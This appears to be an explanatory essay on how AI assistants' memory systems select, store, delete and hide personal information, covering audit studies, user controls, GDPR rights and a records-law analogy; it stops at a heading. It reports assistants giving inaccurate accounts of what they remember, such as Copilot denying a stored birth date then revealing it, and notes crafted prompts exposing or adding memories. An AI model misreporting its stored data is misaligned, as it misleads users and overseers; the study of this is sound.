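If Ana suspects that her assistant has stored her belief about the supplement without the correction, she can open the memory page and look. But the page is only one of four things that someone might want to inspect:

- The *summary shown to the user* is the page or list that Ana can open.
- The *full store* is everything the assistant has kept about her, including notes she can't see and copies of her remarks in summaries and search indexes.
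- The *selection rule* is the prompt, formula or trained behavior that settles what the assistant keeps and retrieves.
- The *rejected material* is whatever the software could have kept and didn't, because it never extracted a remark, scored it too low or lost it in a rewrite.

If the page doesn't mention Ana's drinking, the software may never have extracted it, may have filtered it out, or may have left it off the summary, and the page looks the same to her in each case.

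A user who could read everything the assistant has stored could check whether her remark about her brother's death is there, but if it were missing, she wouldn't know why. The selection rule might explain the omission. If the rule is a prompt asking a language model to save "important" details, however, nobody can tell from the prompt alone whether the model would count the death as important. A list of rejected remarks would show what the software dropped, but not how it uses what it kept.

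Companies offer users little beyond the summary. OpenAI warns that even the sources listed under a personalized answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Its help page describes the selection rule only in general terms, such as relevance. Outside researchers therefore have to use an assistant's behavior to infer what it has stored.

### Asking five assistants what they know

The broadest attempt so far is *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026, which covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from diet and job title to surgery dates and drug use. They chose unusual values, so an assistant that gave the right surgery date had almost certainly retrieved it from memory.

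Each invented person asked for help with everyday tasks, such as writing emails, and mentioned the attributes in passing without asking the assistant to remember anything. The whole study used about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026.

To see what had entered long-term memory, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the memory. They read the visible memory page, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?") and asked about each attribute separately. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods revealed it. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed. The figures for specific questions, and Replika's total, are calculated from the gaps and averages that the researchers published.

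| Product | Visible memory | General question | Specific questions | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

On average, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more than the visible memory did. Gemini and Copilot showed these accounts no stored memories, so everything the questions revealed counts toward that gap. For the three products that did show stored memories, the average gap was about 14 points, and most of it came from ChatGPT.

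Claude's page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, a gap of zero, but the three methods together revealed 26, so at least five stored attributes were missing from the page. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but all of the financial ones, so an assistant that stores little may still store what a user would consider private.

When asked what it remembered, an assistant usually left out much of what it had stored. ChatGPT's answers to the general question covered 26 of its 67 stored attributes, and Claude's covered 5 of 26. Misleading requests and pasted text containing memory cues sometimes exposed or added details that ordinary use had not.

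All these figures use what an assistant reveals as a proxy for what it stores. An assistant can store a fact and decline to reveal it, which would make the totals too low. In one case, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a different request. A model might also infer an attribute from others it has stored, which would make the totals too high. The study also used only two invented people, who made 83 disclosures in about 13 chats each, far more than most users would.

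Claude's and Gemini's memory systems have also changed since July. Gemini now has a summary page, so a new test would probably find a smaller gap for it. The researchers could not test some assistants, including xAI's Grok, whose bot detection kept interrupting their software.

### What remains after deletion

In the last stage of the study, the researchers deleted the memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions. The rate was 23.8% for Copilot, 13.4% for Replika, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. The details ChatGPT still gave included a bowel disease and drug use.

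Before the researchers deleted the memories, the rates were 35.0% for ChatGPT and 24.8% for Copilot, so deletion seemed to have almost no effect on Copilot's memory. But after the chats with pasted text, deletion cut Copilot's rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. Ranking the products would be rash because the results are so uneven and come from two invented people.

Two days may also be too short a wait. According to OpenAI's help page, deletion can take time to spread through its systems, and the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. A test two months later might find less. But a user who deletes a memory probably doesn't expect the assistant to bring it up two days later.

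Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. A model could easily guess that someone is married, though it is very unlikely to guess an unusual surgery date. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, a test that accounts for guessing by including comparison cases in which the system never received the fact. If the system answers correctly in 5% of those cases, a 5% rate after deletion is not evidence of a leak.

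Outsiders can't see why a deleted fact comes back in a commercial product, but one plausible cause is that the software has copied it elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own memory system in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026). They planted a random code in a user's chats, let a model summarize the chats, and then deleted the code from the original text only. They could still recover it from the summaries in about 20% of cases, no less often than when they deleted nothing.

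The rate was only 20%, probably because most summaries never included the code. Where a summary did include it, deleting the original made no difference. Three remedies each brought the rate to zero: rewriting the summary from the cleaned chat, removing the code from every copy, and replacing it everywhere with a "redacted" mark. So the problem is fixable, at least when the software can find the copies. But the deletion test had only 50 cases, and a random code is easy to search for. "Used to drink heavily" might appear in a summary as "avoids alcohol", which a search for the original words would miss.

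An assistant in the middle of a longer task can hold even more copies. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record of a value changed nothing, because the value survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache (results saved for reuse). The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists the tracking of such copies among the least studied parts of the subject.

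Even deleting every copy of a fact may not hide it, because other remarks can reveal it. Ana might delete what she said about drinking but leave behind a request for alcohol-free cocktails, a question about liver tests and a weekly meeting she never misses. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 456 invented secrets hidden in simulated conversations lasting one to three months. In each case, ordinary messages that never stated the secret revealed it when combined.

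After deleting the message that stated the secret, the researchers tested the memory in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the assistant answers a question about the secret using its own search. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers correctly when the researchers hand it all the surviving records related to the secret. The share of the remaining risk that an ordinary test would miss is then

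hidden share = (residual − native) ÷ residual

In one system, which searched whole past sessions, native recovery was 17.3% and residual recovery was 98.7%, so the hidden share was about 82%. Someone questioning that assistant would have thought that deletion had mostly worked, although nearly every secret could still be recovered from the records. Across five memory designs and four models, residual recovery after this deletion was between 85% and 99%.

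Zhang and colleagues then had a model pick ten more messages to delete from twenty that the system's search had found. Residual recovery was still 39% to 76%, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough for any of the secrets. The searches often missed messages that helped reveal a secret, such as a dinner booking, because those messages didn't resemble the secret.

These secrets were unusually hard to erase because the researchers built each one so that an average of 16 different combinations of messages would reveal it. The test for residual recovery also supplied exactly the right records. Most of what Ana says would probably be harder to recover. But the experiment shows why an assistant's failure to answer is weak evidence that it has forgotten, including in the case of Gemini's result of zero.

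### Finding omissions with paired conversations

An auditor can look for omissions by testing the assistant with invented users, as Ma and colleagues did. If the auditor writes the conversations in pairs that differ in one attribute, much as Rickman did with care notes, they can also see whether an omission depends on that attribute.

Suppose the auditor writes 200 conversations in which a user mentions that a brother's death made them leave nursing. The auditor runs each conversation twice in fresh accounts, once with a user named Ana and once with a user named Adam, then checks whether the assistant's memory links the death to the career change.

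| | Kept for Adam | Dropped for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept for Ana** | 90 | 28 |
| **Dropped for Ana** | 12 | 70 |

The assistant kept the link for Ana in 118 cases (59%) and for Adam in 102 (51%). Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes help to show whether the name mattered. The assistant kept the link only for Ana in 28 of them and only for Adam in 12. If the name didn't matter, the two outcomes would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.7% of the time, so the name probably did matter.

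The 40 mismatches count as evidence because most of them go in the same direction. Mismatches alone would prove nothing, since an assistant may save different things when it receives the same conversation twice. The auditor should also be careful when testing many attributes at once, because about one in twenty attributes that make no difference would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Rickman adjusted for this when comparing the frequencies of individual words.

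A fair pair is difficult to write. Rickman excluded notes that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy, and checked that the two versions matched in length. Rickman also dropped one automatic measure of tone because it scored notes that were identical except for gender differently, and this bias could have been mistaken for the model's.

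Some differences are also justified. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for a model that writes such comparisons automatically. The model must remove merely demographic details but keep those that are relevant, as in questions about medical risk or legal rights. If a drug is dangerous for older people, a good memory system might keep the user's age for a 75-year-old and drop it for a 25-year-old. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable before the test can produce a pass or fail result.

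Comparing names can't detect a bad omission that affects both users equally, as in the 70 pairs in the example where the assistant dropped the link for both. The auditor could change the content instead. If the assistant keeps the reason for leaving nursing much more often when it is a move to another city than when it is a death, the selection rule probably treats bereavement as too sensitive to store. The auditor could also have the user mention the death three times instead of once, to see how much the rule depends on repetition.

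An auditor could also test whether an omission matters by putting the dropped statement back and comparing the assistant's answers. *ConMem* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using answers to the same question with and without a particular memory. A second model then labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Restoring Ana's reason for leaving nursing might improve an answer about returning to hospital work but not one about spreadsheets. The labels depend on somebody's idea of a better answer, so the auditor should publish the labelling instructions.

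### Recording what the software rejects

Paired tests are slow, and Ana can't use them to find out what happened to her own remark. The company could find out much more directly if its software recorded each decision when it was made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that this recording must start before anyone complains. If the system never recorded where its memories came from and which ones it used, an auditor can see what it holds now but can only guess how those memories got there.

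A record could distinguish more than keeping and dropping. *TRACE* (2026) describes a memory system in which every candidate gets one of four outcomes:

- *Commit* stores the statement as it is, which would suit Ana's wish for short answers about emails.
- *Commit with a qualifier* stores it with its limits, such as "believes this about the supplement, but the assistant disagreed".
- *Quarantine* holds it, clearly marked, until more evidence arrives. Her wish to quit her job could wait here.
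- *Reject* keeps it out.

Quarantine lets a later reader distinguish a claim the system flagged as doubtful from one it never received. The system also records what evidence would settle whether the claim is true, and reviews the claim when that evidence arrives. If Ana said in the spring that she had accepted a promotion, her statement would be grounds for reviewing the old entry.

MaRS, the Memory-Aware Retention Schema, goes further by having retention decisions explain themselves. Alqithami designed it so that every time the software adds, removes, summarizes or reads a memory, it logs the action, the policy in force, the factors behind the decision and a reason in plain language. One sample reason is "evicted due to low density and high sensitivity". Density here means the value of a memory for the space it takes up:

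density = (usefulness − λ × sensitivity) ÷ length

Usefulness combines factors such as how recent a memory is, how often the system has used it and how closely it relates to the user's current goals. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets its weight. When the store is full, the software tends to remove the memories with the lowest density.

Suppose Ana's remark about drinking has a usefulness of 0.30, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a length of 10 tokens. If λ is 0.5, its density is −0.015, and it will be among the first memories dropped. If λ is 0.2, its density is 0.012, and it may well be kept. Ana could learn from the logged reason that sensitivity counted against the remark, but not why someone chose 0.5 for λ, which is the part she might dispute.

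MaRS also has an "explain" function, which gives a memory's origin and the reason it was kept or recently removed. Users would receive "privacy receipts" listing what the system had stored, condensed or removed. The software builds its reasons from the score, so they reflect how it actually decided. A language model prompted to select memories could also give a reason for each choice, but that reason might sound plausible and have little to do with how the model chose.

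Alqithami evaluated the design in 300 simulated runs that compared ways of forgetting, but didn't test whether real users would understand the receipts or find mistakes with them. The log also starts with the candidates that the software creates, so if the extraction model skips Ana's sentence about her brother, the log will have no entry for it. A company would still need paired conversations to discover that its software overlooks bereavements.

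### When the log becomes a memory

One objection to keeping these records is that they can store what the assistant meant to leave out. If the assistant decides that Ana's drinking is too sensitive to store but then logs "rejected: used to drink heavily", it has still stored that detail, in a place she is less likely to look. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* lists audit records among the places where traces of a memory can remain after it is deleted.

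Some auditable agents are deliberately designed to keep records permanently, which makes this problem worse. In *Springdrift* (2026), the agent's software never changes or deletes a record in normal operation, so an auditor can trace any fact to when it was created. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a permanent log that records every proposal the system refuses and why. Keeping everything is sensible for checking an agent that handles a company's payments, but it is a bad way to handle personal disclosures, such as what someone said about her drinking.

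MaRS logs a short *hash* of the text, a string of characters computed from it, instead of the text itself. This lets an auditor match entries without reading them. The protection is incomplete, because someone with access to the log could compute the hash of "used to drink heavily" and look for a match. The entry also includes the sensitivity score, so it would still reveal that Ana had told the assistant something private on a particular day.

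*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers the same conflict in software that writes programs and concludes that some systems shouldn't keep complete records, because the records' likely harm exceeds their value in diagnosing faults. Its alternatives include blacking out particular fields, keeping records for a shorter time, and not collecting some kinds of information. In Ana's case, the system might log only "one health remark, rejected as sensitive" and delete that entry after a month.

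The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to check the selection rule. That requires examining many decisions, but none of them has to be about a real person. A company can run conversations with invented users through the same software, log every rejected sentence and let auditors read the whole log. For real users, it could keep only statistics, such as the share of remarks about family that the software rejected. These might reveal a pattern that the invented conversations missed, since real people say things that test writers don't think of.

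If Ana asks why the assistant doesn't remember her brother, the company can't explain it using data on invented users or totals. It needs a record about her, and she may reasonably want one. The company could send her a receipt and keep no copy, or let her choose how long it keeps the log. Deleting the log after a month would limit the damage if someone else got hold of it. But people tend to notice a missing memory only when they need it, and Ana might not mention the hospital again for a year. By then the log would be gone, and she would have to tell the assistant about her brother again.

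## Contesting what is remembered: controls, standing rules and legal rights

Ana could restore the memory by telling the assistant about her brother again, but she still wouldn't know why the assistant had dropped it, and nobody would have to tell her. *Contesting* a memory means challenging it in a way that requires someone to respond with a reason or a remedy. When Ana edits a memory, she changes the record herself and the company owes her no answer. She could also switch memory off, but she would give up the whole record to remove one part of it.

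Editing is enough to fix many errors. If the assistant has miscounted Ana's cats, she wants to correct the number quickly, without filing a complaint. She needs a way to contest an entry about her when she can't fix it herself, because she can't see it, the selection rule keeps producing it, or it is in another person's memory store.

### What the controls reach

A control can change an entry, how the assistant uses the entry, or the rule that produced it. Most controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do one of the first two.

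| Control | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: correct or delete a memory | The entry | The original chat, files and connected apps |
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Use | The source of the information |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | New entries and, if the user chooses, use | Existing entries |
| Gemini: edit the memory summary | The entry | Past chats and connected apps |
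| Gemini: personalization off for one chat | Use in that chat | The chat, which can still inform later ones |
| Claude: edit or delete a topic | The entry | The original chat |
| Claude: memory off for one chat | Use and new entries in that chat | The chat, which later searches can find |
| Claude: sensitive-topics switch | The rule for a class of entries | Anthropic's choice of categories |

If Ana selects "Don't mention this again" for her drinking, ChatGPT should bring it up less often. To remove the information, OpenAI tells users to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any files that contain the information, and to disconnect any app that contains it. In a March 2026 version of its help page, Google likewise told users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could recover the information from whichever remained.

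Even a successful deletion can leave a trace. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact about the two cats, it could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. A similar trace about alcohol would reveal much of what Ana wanted to hide.

Switching memory off also works differently across products. Chats that Ana has with Claude while its memory is paused are never added to memory. If she turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, the software may build new memories from any chats still in her history. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting.

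Several controls work only if the user thinks of them early enough. Claude users have to turn memory off for a chat before sending the first message, and ChatGPT users have to choose a temporary chat at the start. But people often disclose things without planning to. Xu and colleagues heard from users who had told an AI more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Claude's newer memory leaves even less time to act because it saves topics during the conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

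Claude's sensitive-topics switch comes closest to letting users change the rule. If Ana turns it on and later off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it saved while it was on. However, she can't use the switch to keep her blood-pressure drug in memory and her drinking out of it, since both concern health.

Claude also explains some of its omissions. According to Anthropic, it shows a one-time notice the first time it declines to save something because the topic is sensitive, and it tells users when they ask it to save something it never stores, such as a government ID number. So Ana might learn from the notice that Claude had left out her drinking, and why. She wouldn't get a notice if Claude had left out a remark as unimportant.

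### What users think is happening

People need a rough idea of how memory works to use these controls well. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, where strangers might get at them. A third group described something close to extraction. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

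Users may disclose too much if they wrongly expect the assistant to forget everything when the window closes, or withhold details that would have improved the answer if they wrongly expect the model to absorb every word. One participant had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database, a reasonable doubt given what FORGETMENOT later found about deletion.

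Participants were particularly uneasy about what the assistant inferred about them. They wanted to see each inference and how confident the assistant was in it, and to be able to delete it, but they knew of no controls for this. The group was young and well educated, and the products have since added summary pages, so the study is better evidence of what people misunderstand than of how common each misunderstanding is today.

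Xu and colleagues observed what people do when they want something forgotten. They gave 15 people a simulated account with 12 saved memories and 8 past chats, plus a scenario based on something each person had regretted telling an AI. Only three found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant to forget by typing a message, and two deleted the conversation.

ChatGPT and Claude both accept typed requests to change what they remember, but making such a request left people unsure whether anything had happened. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and then asked for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember the number, which was still visible higher up in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

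### Rules set in advance

With Xu and colleagues' FENCE, users make the decision once, before the disclosure, by choosing which of 15 categories to keep out of memory.

The categories came from the 179 incidents the researchers collected. Three researchers independently sorted the first 30 and compared their results, then two of them sorted the rest. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, so they recruited 50 more people to check and again found no new categories. Privacy laws already treat some of the categories as sensitive, such as health and ideological beliefs, but not others, including negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable disclosures and tensions with friends or colleagues. Claude's published list of sensitive topics doesn't name career-sensitive information, the category that would cover Ana's complaints about her job.

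Each of the 15 participants tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary deletion afterwards, in varying order.

| Median rating | Deletion afterwards | Standing rules | People who rated rules better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Understanding what memory will do | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Mental effort (lower is easier) | 4 | 3 | 7 / 6 / 2 |

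The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in effort wasn't. Participants had less to clean up, but they had to choose categories and decide when to make exceptions.

The comparison somewhat favored FENCE. It added rules to the ordinary version's controls, but its setup screens also explained how memory worked, which could have raised the scores for understanding even if the rules had no effect. All the participants were American and had previously wanted an AI to forget something. The session took about an hour, which was too short for anyone to need a memory that FENCE had kept out, so the study can't show what users might lose because of this protection.

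The software that applies the rules makes mistakes too. On 1,300 test messages, the small model used in FENCE found 82% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it assigned were correct. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, and 66% of its labels were correct. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in everyday use, because the researchers had filled the test with sensitive messages. Accuracy was worst where the researchers had disagreed, for example over whether a severe workplace injury counted as a traumatic event.

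Even a correct label can lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. They also thought excluding whole conversations was "not ideal", since some run for years.

Xu and colleagues defend strict defaults by arguing that a user can add back something the software wrongly left out, but can't fully take back something it wrongly kept. That seems right for Ana's drinking but less convincing for a penicillin allergy, which FENCE would also exclude by default as health information. The user might not notice the omission until she asked about an antibiotic, and perhaps not even then. The researchers themselves mention allergies as a case for an exception, but the user has to think of making it.

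### What European law adds

Neither FENCE nor the controls in today's products oblige a company to answer a user's challenge. The GDPR does. A company must normally respond to a request within a month, though it can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, it has to explain why and tell the person that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. If Ana lived in the European Union, she would have five main rights:

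- *Access.* She could ask for a copy of her personal data, along with the purposes of using it, how long the company will keep it and where it came from. The copy should cover more than the summary page.
- *Rectification.* She could have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. If the memory recorded that she takes the supplement, she could have it changed to say that she only asked about it.
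- *Erasure.* She could have data deleted if the company no longer needed it, if she withdrew the consent it relied on, or if it had no lawful basis for holding it. The right has exceptions, such as data that a company needs for a legal claim.
- *Objection.* If the company relied on its own "legitimate interests" instead of her consent or a contract, she could object, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue. It would always have to stop using her data for direct marketing.
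- *Limits on automated decisions.* With some exceptions, a company can't make a decision about her by software alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies because of a contract or her explicit consent, she can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

The last right is the only one that mentions contesting a decision, and it is the least likely to apply. If a bank used software to refuse Ana a loan, it would probably have to give her a human review. An assistant that stores her remark about drinking, or mentions it when she asks about wine, is hardly making as serious a decision.

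The other rights fit memory fairly well. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, note that companies usually keep memories in searchable storage, much like a customer database. Finding and correcting an entry there is therefore far easier than removing something from a model's parameters. In their example, a user asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. They treat this as an accuracy problem under the GDPR. California's privacy law also gives consumers a right to correction, and it counts inferences used to profile them as personal information.

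In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the package aims to cut what businesses spend on compliance. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Negotiations on a final text had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position, so the proposal hadn't changed anyone's rights.

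The right of access may be the legal right most worth following, because the Commission's original text would have let companies refuse requests, or charge for them, if people abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. But people have used access requests for other good purposes. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, gives the example of Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights as workers. Turki reports the argument, made in a trade-union institute's study, that the reform would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU. Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories also depended on access requests. A company might argue that requesting data to donate it has nothing to do with protecting it.

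### Why inferences and omissions are harder to challenge

Ana can easily dispute an entry that gets a fact wrong. If the assistant records that she takes a supplement, she can say that she doesn't. An entry such as "is unhappy in her career" is harder to disprove because it interprets things she actually said. The company could reply that two weeks of complaints support it, and no document would settle the matter.

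Two rulings by the EU's highest court illustrate the difficulty. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data, but that the analysis itself wasn't. In *Nowak* (2017), it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. But it added that he couldn't use the right of rectification to correct his wrong answers, because the paper accurately recorded what he had written. By the same reasoning, "believes a supplement can replace her medication" could be an accurate record of what Ana believed last winter, even though it now leads to bad answers. Her better argument would be that the entry is incomplete without the correction or a date.

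Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people much better against misuse of the data they provide than against the conclusions companies draw from it. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable.

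Suppose the assistant concluded from a request for alcohol-free cocktails and a question about liver tests that Ana had a drinking problem. To defend the entry under this proposal, the company would have to show that she had sent both messages, that such messages reliably indicate a drinking problem, and that an assistant that helps with emails should be drawing that conclusion. A company could write justifications for classes of inference, such as those about addiction, though not for every small inference a language model makes.

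The proposal wouldn't help much with omissions, because when the assistant drops Ana's remark about her brother, there is no inference to justify. The existing right to have incomplete data completed looks more promising, but it depends on the company's purpose in using the data. The company could say that it doesn't need to know about a bereavement to help someone write emails. That reply would have some legal support, since companies may collect only the personal data they need for their purposes.

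### Other people in Ana's memory

Ana's memory store also contains information about people who never agreed to be in it. Her late brother has no rights under the GDPR, which doesn't cover the dead, though individual countries can make their own rules. If Ana asks how to support Tom, a colleague being treated for depression, his depression could enter a record he has never seen. Claude's memory covers the people in a user's life, and Google describes Gemini as drawing on insights about the user's relationships.

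Ana is probably free to discuss Tom, because the GDPR exempts what people do in their purely personal lives. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the tools they use, so the company behind the assistant has its own duties to Tom. In principle, he could ask the company what information it holds about him and have that information erased.

In practice, Tom would first have to suspect that the entry existed. The company would then have to search other users' memories for the right Tom, and if it found him, its answer would reveal that someone had been discussing his health. The law allows a company to withhold a copy of data if sharing it would harm another person's rights, in this case Ana's. Deleting the entry would also make the assistant less helpful to her the next time she asked about him. The Commission's rejected definition could have weakened Tom's position further, because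 a company that couldn't realistically identify him might have argued that the entry wasn't his personal data.

Since Tom can hardly contest the entry, it makes more sense for the assistant not to create it. It could remember that Ana has a colleague called Tom and leave out his diagnosis. FENCE has a category for family and other close relations, but one participant warned that users may take a label like "personal identifying information" to mean only information about themselves. Anthropic's description is similarly ambiguous, since its list of what Claude leaves out by default begins with "your health", which might or might not include Tom's.

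### Whether user control is enough

There is a good argument for leaving these decisions to users. Only Ana knows how bad it would be for a colleague to see the remark about her drinking, and people want different things done with the same information. Two participants in the FENCE study wanted such different things that no company could have chosen correctly for both. One wanted the assistant to remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again. The other treated emotional disclosures like diary entries, which the assistant could write down but shouldn't bring up later.

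Reading the entries also takes less effort than critics sometimes suggest. The 65 people with memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 each on average, which would take a few minutes to read. Thinking about them takes Ana much longer, because she has to imagine how each entry might affect a future conversation. Reading the entries also won't show her what the assistant left out.

Defaults strongly influence people who don't make that effort. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% did. With no default, 79% agreed. The default therefore mattered most when it went against what people tended to choose without one.

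People can resist a default when someone asks them to choose. Only four of the 15 people who tried FENCE kept all its categories switched on, but the study was supervised and required them to choose categories. Claude and ChatGPT users have to find the setting first, and in the same study only three people found the memory page when they had a reason to look for it.

A company can also change a default after users have learned it. In August 2026, Anthropic described memory as off by default for organizations that subscribe to Claude. By November, memory was on by default for members of most organizations created since 31 October, unless they had already turned it off. The effect of turning memory off also changed. In August, an organization that turned it off permanently deleted everyone's entries. By November, the entries stayed, but members couldn't view or delete them until the organization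 turned memory back on.

If Ana used Claude through her employer and the employer turned memory off, an entry about her wish to quit could remain stored, with no button for her to delete it. In Europe she could still make a legal request to have it erased. But workplace software providers usually handle data on the employer's behalf, so she would probably have to send the request to her employer.

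## Overseeing the selection rule: lessons from records law and platform regulation

If Ana gets an entry corrected or erased, only her memory store changes. The selection rule that produced the entry stays the same, so it still applies to everyone else and may produce the same entry about her next week.

Some faults in a selection rule can't be detected from a single account. In the invented audit of Ana and Adam, the assistant kept the user's reason for leaving nursing eight percentage points more often for Ana. A user named Adam whose reason was dropped couldn't tell whether his name had mattered, because the assistant often dropped it for Ana too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size among real users, a researcher would need about 600 people with each name. Other faults are too small for one person to pursue. A rule that gives each user one bad answer every five years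 gives a million users 200,000 bad answers a year.

Somebody therefore has to examine the rule itself. Governments have long had to do this for their own files, and American courts have twice stopped the destruction of records because nobody had properly justified the rule for destroying them.

### Retention schedules

A *retention schedule* is a published list of the kinds of records an organization holds, how long it keeps each kind, and why. US federal agencies need the National Archives' approval before they destroy records. An agency proposes a schedule and the Archives invites public comments, so outsiders can read the selection rule before it takes effect. The head of the Archives then decides whether the records have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep.

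### The FBI files

In 1946 the National Archives gave the FBI continuing permission to destroy files from its field offices. Steinwall (1986) recounts in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* that the FBI had led archivists to believe its headquarters held duplicates or reports of the same material. The archivists had looked at a few files that the FBI picked out and didn't look again until 1978. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director until 1972, let no outsider see raw files.

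The FBI destroyed few records until the mid-1970s, when its headquarters was filling about one more filing cabinet a day. In 1975 and 1976 it asked the National Archives for new permission to destroy records. The requests were half a page at most, and the Archives promptly agreed. In the two years to September 1978, the FBI destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office material, more than twice what the field offices still held in 1979.

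A 1974 change to the Freedom of Information Act gave the public a way to see FBI files. Historians who obtained some of them found that field offices had recorded things headquarters hadn't. In a 1966 memo that later became public, an FBI official explained how agents used notes marked "Do Not File" to get approval for illegal break-ins. Anyone who relied on the official files would have missed the break-ins, the information that mattered most to the people whose homes agents had entered.

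Under public pressure, the Archives compared 76 field office files with their headquarters counterparts in 1978. It concluded that headquarters had adequately summarized everything of research value, but FBI staff had chosen the 76 files.

In June 1979, historians, journalists, campaign groups and people the FBI had investigated sued the FBI and the National Archives. Some of the Archives' staff testified that they could judge the FBI's plans to destroy records without seeing a single document. Judge Harold Greene called this "wholly incredible" and halted the destruction in January 1980.

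In *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster* (1983), the government argued that the records laws exist for its own benefit, so outsiders couldn't sue over them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Congress had told agencies to protect the rights of people directly affected by their work and to consider research value, so both those people and researchers had enough of an interest to sue. The judges also noted that agencies have a built-in incentive to dispose of records of their mistakes.

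The judges overruled Greene on several points, including inspection. The law allowed archivists to inspect the files but didn't require it. It did require them to examine each schedule critically, and the schedules of 1975 and 1976 contained almost nothing to examine. In one, the FBI stated only that the files had lost their value, and in the other, only that headquarters had originals, duplicates or summaries. Greene had also found the criteria in the fuller 1977 schedule too vague. The judges accepted the criteria but faulted the schedule for three reasons, including that it didn't take account of the legal rights of people the FBI had dealt with.

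The judges allowed the FBI to replace files with summaries if it explained why the summaries would serve researchers and the people affected, as well as the bureau. When an assistant consolidates its memories, there is the same question of whether the summary serves anyone besides the organization that keeps it. "Former nurse" may be an adequate summary of Ana's remark for a company that helps her write emails, but it's a poor one for Ana.

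Complying took years. Greene set deadlines after the government had made no real progress for more than a year. The National Archives eventually formed a 17-member task force for what it called the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in its history. Greene accepted the resulting schedule in September 1986.

Steinwall points out that the archivists had generally followed accepted practice. They cited Schellenberg, who had put the government's needs ahead of those of scholars and the public. Steinwall argues that archivists who rely on an agency's description of its own records remove the check that appraisal is supposed to provide. An auditor who relied on a company's account of what its assistant remembers would make the same mistake.

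### The detention records

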